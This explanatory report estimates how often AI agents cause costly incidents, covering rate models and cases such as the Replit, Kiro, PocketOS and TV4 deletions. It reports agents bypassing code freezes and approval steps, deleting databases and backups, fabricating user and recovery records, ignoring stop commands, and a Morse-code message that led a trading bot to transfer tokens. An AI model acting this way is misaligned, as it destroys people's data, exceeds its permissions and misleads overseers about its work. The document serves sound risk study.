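# How often autonomous software agents cause costly incidents

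## What is being counted and how a rate is estimated

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions through tools, without a person approving every step. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web browser, a company database or a payment account. An agent that misuses one of them can delete records, take a service offline or send money to the wrong place before anyone notices. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system.

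The rate of costly incidents is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. Both numbers are hard to obtain, because researchers disagree about which events to count and companies rarely publish how much their customers use agents. An estimate therefore has to start with definitions, and small changes in them have a large effect on the result.

### Agents, chatbots and scripts

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve a goal. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then writes a request, such as a command to run or a page to open. Ordinary code carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit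 on time or cost.

A chatbot without tools only produces text, so its mistakes usually do damage when a person acts on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, points out that agents can cause harm directly. A fixed script also acts directly, but a programmer has chosen its steps in advance. For example, a refund script pays any claim under $50 that has a valid order number and rejects the rest. A chatbot drafts a reply for an employee to send. An agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order, works out what the company owes and issues the payment. The script can repeat one mistake thousands of times, but its rules limit what that mistake can be. The agent can handle claims that nobody foresaw, but it can also make unforeseen mistakes.

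In practice, the line between agents and other software is unclear. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), more loosely describes a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed, which could include a self-driving car. A wider definition adds both incidents and use, so the rate can rise or fall. Incidents and use therefore need to be counted under the same definition. They also need a consistent rule for teams of agents, since ten agents working together on one task might count as one session or as ten.

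### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an agent's action or failure to act harms a real person or organization. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or undone before it harmed anyone. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer table overnight. If a backup restores the table before the shop opens, the event is a near miss. If customers cannot log in for an hour, it is an incident, though it may cost little.

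The most widely used official definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial losses count as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a near miss.

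*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition of an incident that includes near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. This makes sense for safety engineers, because they can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident. But it inflates the numerator in an estimate of losses by including events that caused no loss.

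The OECD also has higher grades: a serious incident, and a disaster that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Neither specifies a financial loss, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. An estimate of costly incidents needs a dollar threshold, and three useful ones are $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion. It also needs a rule for which losses count, since the bill for restoring a database may be far smaller than the sales lost while it was down.

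### How definitions change the count

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. It collects 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Many describe security flaws that researchers demonstrated before anyone came to harm. Readers can use its published breakdown to narrow the count one condition at a time.

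| Condition added | Records left |
|---|---|
| Any agent-related event in the catalogue | 487 |
| A real party suffered a consequence | 184 |
| A generative AI system itself took the action | 81 |
| No attacker triggered the event | 34 |
| The loss exceeded $1 million | Unknown |

The last row is empty because too few public sources state a loss. Both 487 and 34 may be correct descriptions of the catalogue, although the first is fourteen times the second. Neither figure is a rate, because Kumar and colleagues have no data on how many agents were running. They warn against reading their counts as estimates of failure frequency.

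Of the harmful records in the catalogue, 92 involve attacks in the wild and 87 involve no adversary, so excluding attacks removes about half of them. The two should be counted separately because their frequencies depend on different things. A failure with no adversary can happen whenever an agent is working, so its frequency should rise roughly in line with use, while the frequency of attacks depends on how many attackers there are and what they choose to target. Attack trends are also hard to measure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) could not classify the trend in cyberattacks because attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

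Disagreement about what caused an incident also changes the count. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. One could blame the agent for a bad decision, the user for letting it run unwatched, or the setup for granting more access than the task required. Ezell and colleagues treat such explanations as complementary links in a causal chain. The OECD's reporting form, presented in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), similarly lets a reporter tick several boxes for one event, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error.

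The simplest counting rule is to include an event if the agent's action or inaction helped cause the harm, and to record the other causes too. A stricter rule that excluded every case of weak access controls would remove many of the failures that businesses most want to predict. The simple rule still leaves doubtful cases. Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their records. Among events in which they judged that an agent or other autonomous system had acted, excluding the debatable ones reduces the number with real harm from 124 to 100.

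Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes these decisions explicit: among a given group, exposed to a given opportunity for harm, how many events of a given kind occur in a given period? For agents, the question might be: among companies that let an agent change live systems, how many incidents that involve no adversary and cost more than $1 million occur per calendar year?

### Exposure, rate and severity

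Once the question is fixed, the expected number of costly incidents is a product of three quantities:

expected costly incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents above the threshold

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that agents complete 10 million sessions in a year, one session in 100,000 causes an incident, and 1% of incidents cost more than $1 million. We would then expect 100 incidents that year, one of them costing more than $1 million. If one incident in 10,000 costs more than $100 million, the expected number above that threshold is 0.01 a year, or one every hundred years at that level of use.

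The units have to match, so an incident rate per session must be multiplied by a number of sessions, and a rate per company per year by the total years that companies spent using agents. The loss per incident is usually the hardest factor to estimate because losses have a heavy tail. A few very large events make up much of the total, and a short record may contain none of them.

Leaving out exposure can reverse a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many chatbot conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot responded badly. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while such conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million. Total harm therefore grew, but the rate per conversation fell by a little under half. These figures rest on proxies, mainly OpenAI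 data extrapolated to other companies, and under their own model, the probability that use rose while the rate fell was only 59%.

A count taken from news reports also depends on the chance that an incident becomes public. If journalists start covering agent failures twice as closely, the count can double even if nothing else changes.

Errors in the formula's terms also compound. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty as a multiple, so an uncertainty factor of 3 means the true value probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If all three terms have an uncertainty factor of 3 and their errors are independent, their product has an uncertainty factor of about 6.7. The estimate of one costly incident a year in the invented example then becomes a range from 0.15 to 6.7 a year.

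### The Poisson model and the rule of three

An expected number is an average, and a forecast usually needs a probability. The standard bridge between them is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number for the year is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Setting k to zero gives the chance of a year without incidents, e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). When one incident is expected per year (λ = 1), that chance is 63%. The chance of two or more is 26%, so a year with two incidents after a year with none is weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed.

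Self-driving cars give a rough illustration. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 incidents reported in the media over 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month. A Poisson model with that average predicts that 56% of months will have no incident, and 57% had none. This match is only weak support for the model, because Abraham and colleagues also describe surges and recoveries in the series, which are hard to detect by counting empty months. For incidents involving deepfakes, they used a negative binomial model, which is related to the Poisson but allows counts to vary more widely.

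Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the agents in their index depend on the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families. A flaw in one of these families could produce a common-cause failure, in which many systems go wrong together because they share a component. If 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a costly incident in a year, the expected number of incidents is one, whether or not the failures are related. If the companies fail independently, the chance of at least one incident is 63%. If incidents can only come from a single fault that affects every company, there is a 99% chance of no incidents that year and a 1% chance of 100 at once. A long period without incidents would look reassuring in both cases, but it would be much weaker evidence of low risk in the second.

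The incident rate may be above zero even if no incident has happened yet. If each trial independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper 95% bound on the probability after n trials with no incident. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A company that has run 10,000 agent sessions without an incident can therefore put its rate below about one in 3,300. If it plans a million sessions next year, that record is still consistent with up to about 300 incidents. To put the rate below one in a million, it would need three million incident-free sessions similar to the ones it plans to run. Sessions spent tidying spreadsheets provide little evidence about the incident rate in sessions that change a payment system. The same arithmetic explains why *When Compliance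 Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) estimates that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate differences in severe outcomes.

### Updating a rate when events arrive

When there are only a few events, the raw average is unstable. Three incidents in the first year give an estimated rate of three a year, and a Poisson model with that rate gives a 95% chance of another incident next year. The gamma-Poisson method makes the estimate less dependent on that one year by combining the new count with earlier information.

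The method represents uncertainty about the yearly rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The first behaves like a number of past events and the second like the time spent watching for them. A starting belief, or prior, of Gamma(1, 2 years) has a mean of 0.5 a year and carries about as much information as seeing one event in two years. Updating the prior adds the new events to the first parameter and the new time to the second. Three events in one year turn Gamma(1, 2) into Gamma(4, 3), which has a mean of about 1.33 a year. The rate is still very uncertain, since the central 95% of the new distribution runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 a year.

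The probability of no event in the next year is (3/4)^4, or 32%, so the probability of at least one is 68%. Inserting the mean of 1.33 into the Poisson formula would give 74%. The gamma-Poisson figure is lower because it accounts for the chance that the true rate is well below the mean and the three events were bad luck.

This calculation assumes constant exposure, which is a poor assumption for a technology whose use is growing quickly. If use triples next year and the rate per session stays the same, that year counts as three years of exposure at the old level. The expected number of incidents then rises to four, and the probability of at least one rises to 94%.

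### Choosing a reference class

The prior usually comes from a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the new one for their base rate to be informative. The base rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. A good reference class has the same failure mechanism as the new case, a reasonably complete list of incidents, a known exposure, and enough incidents to estimate a rate.

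It is hard to make a class both specific and large. "Coding agents with access to live systems at banks" closely matches the case of a bank considering one, but the class may contain no public incidents and no published usage. "All software failures" contains a huge number of events, most of which have little to do with agents. A class can be both specific and large for a mature technology such as commercial aviation. A new technology has no such record yet, so forecasters use the records of several older technologies that each partly resemble it.

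Algorithmic trading resembles agent use because the software commits real money faster than people can intervene, but it mostly follows rules that people wrote. Scripted office automation covers many of the same tasks as agents, but with fixed steps. Cloud outages and misconfigurations involve the same infrastructure and powerful permissions, but a person usually makes the mistake. Self-driving cars are closer to agents in one respect, because an AI model chooses the actions. Their data are also unusually good, because companies testing them on California's public roads must report collisions and the state records the miles driven. But their accidents are physical, so collision data are of little use for estimating the cost of a deleted database.

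The gamma-Poisson method lets a forecaster give partial weight to an imperfect reference class. Suppose an older technology produced 10 comparable events in 20 years. At full weight, that record gives a Gamma(10, 20) prior, and three agent incidents in a year raise the mean rate only from 0.5 to 0.62 per year, with a 45% chance of at least one incident in the following year. A forecaster who thinks the older technology deserves a tenth of that weight divides both parameters by ten. This gives the Gamma(1, 2) prior from the earlier example, and the same three incidents now imply a 68% chance. The two forecasts differ only because of a judgment about how closely the older technology resembles agents.

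## How agents have caused losses so far

Past incidents involving agents are the closest comparison for future ones. Few are on record, and reports rarely include the financial cost, but a handful have enough public detail to trace events from the task to the recovery. Four of these had no known attacker: the Replit deletion of July 2025, an Amazon outage in December 2025, the deletion of a booking database in April 2026, and the loss of a Swedish television season in October 2026, though AI's role in the last is disputed.

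### Replit

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using Replit's agent. He was trying out vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want and an AI model writes it, and he documented the experiment publicly. The agent had access to the production database, which was live and held real records.

The Stack, a technology news site, reports that an agent bypassed a code freeze, ran a command in error and wiped a database. The command went through, so the freeze evidently did not lock the database. The agent also generated fake user records, which make a loss harder to notice because a quick look at the database would still show users.

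Lemkin rolled the damage back by hand within a couple of hours. Replit had no way to undo only the agent's actions, so recovery depended on restoring old backups. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologized and called the deletion unacceptable.

The recovery was so quick that the case falls near the line between an incident and a near miss. *AI agent systems*, a listing in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, includes Lemkin, SaaStr and the end users of the database involved among those harmed. By that listing, the case was an incident, though probably an inexpensive one.

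### Amazon's Kiro

The Financial Times reported that a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, came after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes (cited in Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). The Stack adds that Kiro bypassed approval steps, wiped a production environment and began recreating it. Deleting and rebuilding is a common way to clear a fault in a test system, which customers don't depend on, but here it took down Cost Explorer, a tool AWS customers use to track their spending, for 13 hours in China.

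Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access controls, saying the engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions. This is compatible with the Financial Times account, because an engineer can grant too much access and an agent can then use it badly.

If any event that an agent's action helped cause is included, the Kiro event counts as an incident under both the Financial Times's account and Amazon's. If each event may have only one cause, it counts under the Financial Times's account but not under Amazon's. A single-cause rule would also exclude similar accidents but keep the same agents' successful sessions in the measure of use, so the estimated incident rate would fall without any agent becoming safer.

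Amazon's interpretation is more useful for estimating how many incidents agents add compared with engineers doing the same work. Suppose that engineers with certain permissions destroy a live environment once in 10,000 changes, while agents with the same permissions do so once in 5,000. Over a million changes, agents would cause 200 incidents, 100 more than engineers would. An insurer covering agents needs to know the total, while a company deciding whether to replace manual work with agents needs to know the difference.

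A similar dispute followed outages of Amazon's website and app in March 2026. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and CNBC reported that the reference had disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. Even the original wording leaves it unclear how many of the incidents agents caused, because an "assisted" change may be code that an AI model wrote and an engineer chose to release, which is closer to a chatbot giving bad advice than to an agent acting on a live system.

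### PocketOS

PocketOS runs a rental management platform whose customers include car rental businesses. In April 2026, its database went missing while Jer Crane was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, for a routine task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It could reach PocketOS's storage by sending commands directly to Railway, a cloud hosting company, through Railway's programming interface.

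The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task. Nine seconds is too short for someone watching the screen to understand what is happening and stop it. The agent also deleted the backups, and a 30-hour outage followed. PocketOS and its customers lost reservations and customer records. The OECD entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is a weak source for details, but the AI Incident Database lists the same deletion with three reports attached.

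Replit had usable backups, which limited the damage to a few hours. At PocketOS, the agent had access to the backups, and the outage lasted more than a day.

### The Swedish television season

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition that the channel TV4 planned to premiere on November 22. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material. The sources did not expect the files to be recovered. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, put the loss at many hundreds of days of work.

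TV4 initially confirmed a "technical breakdown" but had no information about AI. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its program director, Mia Lindqvist, later denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". She said the main problem was a backup that did not work. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could re-edit the season from scratch. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the new premiere date as 2027.

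The dispute was still unresolved in the press when Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) covered it. Five days after the first report, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) presented TV4's denial as settling the matter. But as Landymore points out, Lindqvist's statement does not rule out AI involvement. It is consistent with a person deleting the wrong folder by hand or telling an agent to delete it.

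The evidence on the other side comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper and from a broadcaster that knows more about its own production but has an interest in how the story sounds. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent made the deletion can add 0.3 to the count, and change that figure if Mastiff publishes its logs.

### A loss triggered by an attacker

In May 2026, a user of the social network X sent a message in Morse code that led a trading bot to transfer about $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. The bot, Bankrbot, was linked to Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the token, DRB, among those harmed.

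This kind of attack is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's message as text in the same input. A stranger can therefore word a message so that the model treats it as an instruction. The bot could make the transfer without a person's approval.

Wide access and a missing approval step contribute to both attacks and accidents, but losses from attacks should be larger on average and come in clusters. An attacker who wants money looks for an agent that controls a lot of it, and can try the same message on similar agents until their owners fix the weakness. An accidental deletion hits whichever system the agent is working on, which is usually not the company's most valuable one.

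Token thefts are easier to price than accidents such as a deleted customer table, because tokens have a market value at the moment of transfer. An average of all agent losses with a published dollar figure would therefore mostly describe thefts and be a poor guide to the cost of accidents.

Some events don't fit easily into either group. In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents being tested had reached the systems of outside organizations. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, treats this as a warning sign of lost control.

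### Later accidents

Many of the later accidents in the AI Incident Database resemble the one at Replit. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory, and another deleted an engineer's production database during what was meant to be local testing. An agent using Claude Opus 5 reset a live database while working on its structure. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files and the version history that developers would normally use to recover them.

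In another case, an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 took down a production portal and fabricated recovery records. These models are all newer than the one involved in the Replit deletion, so more capable models have not eliminated this kind of failure. The rate per session may still have fallen, because people use agents far more than they did in 2025.

In one data exposure case listed in the database, coding agents reportedly placed more than 13,000 internal images from hundreds of organizations in public code repositories. Most of the individual exposures may have been minor. The case could count as one incident with a common cause or as several hundred small ones, depending on the counting rule.

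### The largest loss with a price

The largest documented loss with a stated amount is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Attackers started the incident and used an AI tool in one step, according to the company's incident report, as summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). They infected one engineer's computer in June, then used a fake job interview to infect a colleague's in September. On October 20 they used the colleague's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers.

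By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion. That leaves about $3.45 billion, still far above the $1 billion threshold.

It is less clear how much of this loss belongs in a count of agent incidents. The AI tool helped the attackers move between computers, but a script carried out the theft itself. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) ties the theft to vibe coding because the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement. But he downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary tool for installing software, and no agent acted at that stage. A broad count of attacks involving AI tools should include the theft, but a count of failures without an adversary should not.

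The exact costs reported for accidents are much smaller. The AI Incident Database lists an unauthorized purchase of $31.43 by Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. No accident caused by an agent appears to have a documented cost above $1 million.

Some undocumented losses could have reached $1 million. The PocketOS outage would have had to cost the company and its customers about $33,000 an hour for 30 hours. The Kiro incident would have had to cost about $77,000 an hour, which seems high for the loss of a tool that reports spending in one country. For the Swedish television season, if a day of editing costs $600, the lost work alone would reach $1 million at about 1,700 days. "Many hundreds of days" suggests less than that, but a postponed premiere may also cost the channel advertising income. The season is therefore a plausible candidate for a loss above $1 million, but it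 also has the weakest evidence that an agent was responsible.

### The steps that recur

The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live environment of DataTalks.Club, including a database with years of course data. The deletion involved Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a written description. Nolan traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove. The database's snapshots were deleted too, but Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS support.

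These accidents tend to start with ordinary work, such as an update, a cleanup or a test. The agent has credentials for live systems as well as the ones it needs for the task. It then acts on the wrong target, or uses far too broad a command on the right one. Claude Code can ask for permission before such actions, but some users save time by letting it proceed without asking. Grigorev later wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent make and run the changes from start to finish.

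The losses occur when an agent runs a command that the system cannot easily reverse. Such commands have existed for decades, and people misuse them too. An agent can run one seconds after making a mistake, and the person responsible often finds out only when the service stops working. False records, as in the Replit incident, can delay that discovery further.

Once data is lost, the cost depends largely on whether a good copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach. At PocketOS, the backups disappeared along with the database. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared too, but AWS could still help him. In the Swedish case, the backup failed for reasons that remain unclear, but the raw footage survived and allowed a slow and expensive recovery.

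These steps can be written as a product of probabilities. Suppose that an agent attempts a destructive command on the wrong target in one session out of 10,000, that its credentials allow the command in 10% of those sessions, and that backups fail 20% of the time. The chance of a permanent loss is then

1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500,000 sessions.

If the same credentials also let the command delete the backups, the last factor rises from 0.20 to 1 and the chance of a loss becomes one in 100,000. The loss is then five times as frequent, although the agent makes mistakes at the same rate. If the credentials allowed the command in 1% of those sessions, the loss would be a tenth as frequent. The rate of mistakes measured in tests is therefore not enough to predict losses, which also depend on how companies set up access and backups.

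| Date | System | Loss | Recovery | Disputed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit agent, SaaStr database | Live records; no dollar figure | Manual rollback within hours | No major dispute |
| December 2025 | Amazon's Kiro, Cost Explorer in China | 13-hour outage; no dollar figure | Service returned after 13 hours | Agent's action, or user error and broad permissions |
| Reported March 2026 | Claude Code, DataTalks.Club | Live site and course database; no dollar figure | Data restored with help from AWS | Setup mistake and reliance on the agent both contributed |
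| April 2026 | Cursor agent, PocketOS | Database and backups; no dollar figure | 30-hour outage, with significant data loss | No major dispute |
| May 2026 | Bankrbot, linked to Grok | About $200,000 in tokens | Not stated | Attacker's message |
| October 2026 | Server with edited episodes for TV4 | Finished edit of a season; no dollar figure | New edit from raw footage, premiere in 2027 | AI agent, or human error and a failed backup |
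| October 2026 | Binance wallets, with an internal AI tool involved | About $6.3 billion | About $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted by November 3 | Attackers; the AI tool's share is unclear |

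## What public incident databases can and cannot show

The cases above are a small part of the public record. Several organizations keep lists of AI failures, ranging from 44 entries to about 18,000, and journalists often quote the totals as evidence that failures are becoming more common. The lists differ in length mainly because their compilers search different sources and include different kinds of events. None records how much people use agents, so none gives a failure rate on its own.

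### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database groups public reports about the same event under one number. Its definition, as quoted by Shadow AI Watch, covers "harms or near harms", so a record need not involve a loss. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) lists 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference of 129, because a difference of more than about 50 would be unusual if incidents followed the Poisson model and the underlying rate had stayed the same.

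These totals cover every kind of AI, and agents account for few of the records. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 and places 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, six of the 11 involve attackers or scammers, two happened while AI companies were evaluating their models, and two involve people relying on an AI system's advice or analysis. Only one clearly involves an agent in ordinary use acting without an attacker. That agent tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta despite commands to stop.

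Thirteen of the new titles mention Kosovo, which is more than the whole agent group contains. Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through local news. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched, and that the delay between an event and its record varies considerably. A similar search for deleted databases could produce a surge in recorded agent incidents even if they happened no more often.

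The OECD's monitor uses software for most of this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards AI events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article and gives the event the most common label among its articles. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already listed and determines whether to merge them.

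The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so the monitor can count a story more than once if it stays in the news. It can also count many incidents as one, as in the entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, which is based on news coverage of another tracker's monthly statistics on more than 300 incidents.

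The OECD gives two averages for the monitor's output, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and a recent average above 300 a month, both closer to the lower figure. The monitor's method changed in November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying older events, so comparisons across that date need care.

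People choose the entries in the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy (AIAAIC) repository. It covers other algorithms and automation as well as AI, and an event can qualify by causing public controversy. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that it held 2,249 records in June 2026, compared with 1,505 in the AI Incident Database.

### The Agent Incident Registry

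The Agent Incident Registry has a narrower subject and stricter rules of evidence. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including existing databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They required each record to have a retrievable web page and an exact quotation establishing the event or the security flaw. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not find that support.

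Each record is one disclosed event or flaw, whatever its size, so an attack with thousands of victims counts the same as one person's lost folder. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person reviewed all of them. Because the reviewer could see the curator's labels, the review could catch errors but could not measure how often two people would independently agree.

A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends heavily on how events become public, as the figures for the full catalog show, so it does not show that a quarter of agents' mistakes cause harm.

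| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Security flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Security researchers try to publish a flaw before anyone exploits it, so their reports rarely involve harm. Accidents usually become public because they did damage. If an agent nearly deletes a database, people outside the company may never learn of it, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how often accidents cause harm. The figure also covers more than software agents. A generative AI system took the action in only 38 of the 92 failures that involved no adversary, and 34 of those 38 caused harm. Most of the others involve physical machines controlled by other kinds of AI.

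The overall share of records with actual harm also depends on a few prolific publishers. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with actual harm. Without that site the share rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

Harm occurred in 8% of the catalog's records for assistants, 8% for systems that needed approval for consequential actions, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But attacks in the wild and accidents make up 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records and only 7 of the 83 assistant records. Most records of those two kinds involve harm, so the fully autonomous group would have a higher share even if autonomy did not make agents more dangerous.

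Comparing only failures with no adversary removes much of this distortion. Harm occurred in 16 of 17 such records for semi-autonomous systems and in 13 of 16 for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every autonomy level had the same mix of attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which do not rise steadily with autonomy. These comparisons don't establish whether autonomy increases risk, because the catalog has no usage figures for each kind of system and only three accidents or attacks involving systems that needed approval.

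The registry has other gaps besides financial losses. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of the 487 records, and for 390 records the sources give no information on whether safeguards worked.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how frequent agent failures appear to be. They prepared the catalog and their merging decisions for release so that others can check them. They also plan to run a correction process independently of the employer, but it was not yet operating when they completed the dataset.

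### A vendor's count of cases without an attacker

A larger count of accidents comes from Cyera, a data security company that sells a product for controlling agents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They filtered these with a language model and a manual review, which left 344 verified cases. In 188 of those, an AI system directly harmed an organization without an outside attacker.

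The categories do not add up to either total. Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, for a sum of 218. Some cases may belong to two categories, but they do not explain the difference. They also describe the 188 cases in two ways, first as harm without an attacker and later as cases that involved companies' live systems.

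The 137 damage cases consist of 65 deletions, 30 disruptions, 23 cases of hidden data corruption and 19 financial losses. The disruptions include robotaxis that stranded their passengers, which many definitions of a software agent would exclude. Three cases listed as separate each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop. The identical amounts may be a coincidence, or some of the reports may describe the same event.

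Cyera drew partly on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's trackers, so its count of 188 does not independently confirm theirs. That count is best treated as one vendor's rough tally, but it suggests that a wider search finds more accidents than the 34 harmful ones Kumar and colleagues attribute to generative AI systems.

### Social media posts and companies' own reports

The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for failures that may never reach the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory counts cases of scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that differ from those of its users or developers. It also counts related behavior, such as an agent ignoring a direct instruction or claiming to have finished work it never did.

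*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the first five months of results, from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. The researchers collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI and a possible problem and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A fast language model flagged 183,420 of them as possible reports. It was instructed to keep borderline posts, so most of those it flagged were unlikely to qualify as incidents. A stronger model then scored each flagged post from 0 to 9, and 895 received at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

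A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behavior that looks misaligned or covert and is harder to explain as an ordinary error. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. As a test of the scoring, two people and nine models rated 52 posts. Agreement between the chosen model and the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.70 between the two people. The model was therefore about as consistent as a human reviewer, but consistent scoring does not detect faked screenshots or posts that leave out part of the story.

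The Observatory's total is a poor substitute for a count of operational incidents. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. The Observatory's rules also require the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which excludes some accidents that matter to businesses. For example, an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong database could cause a large loss without scheming.

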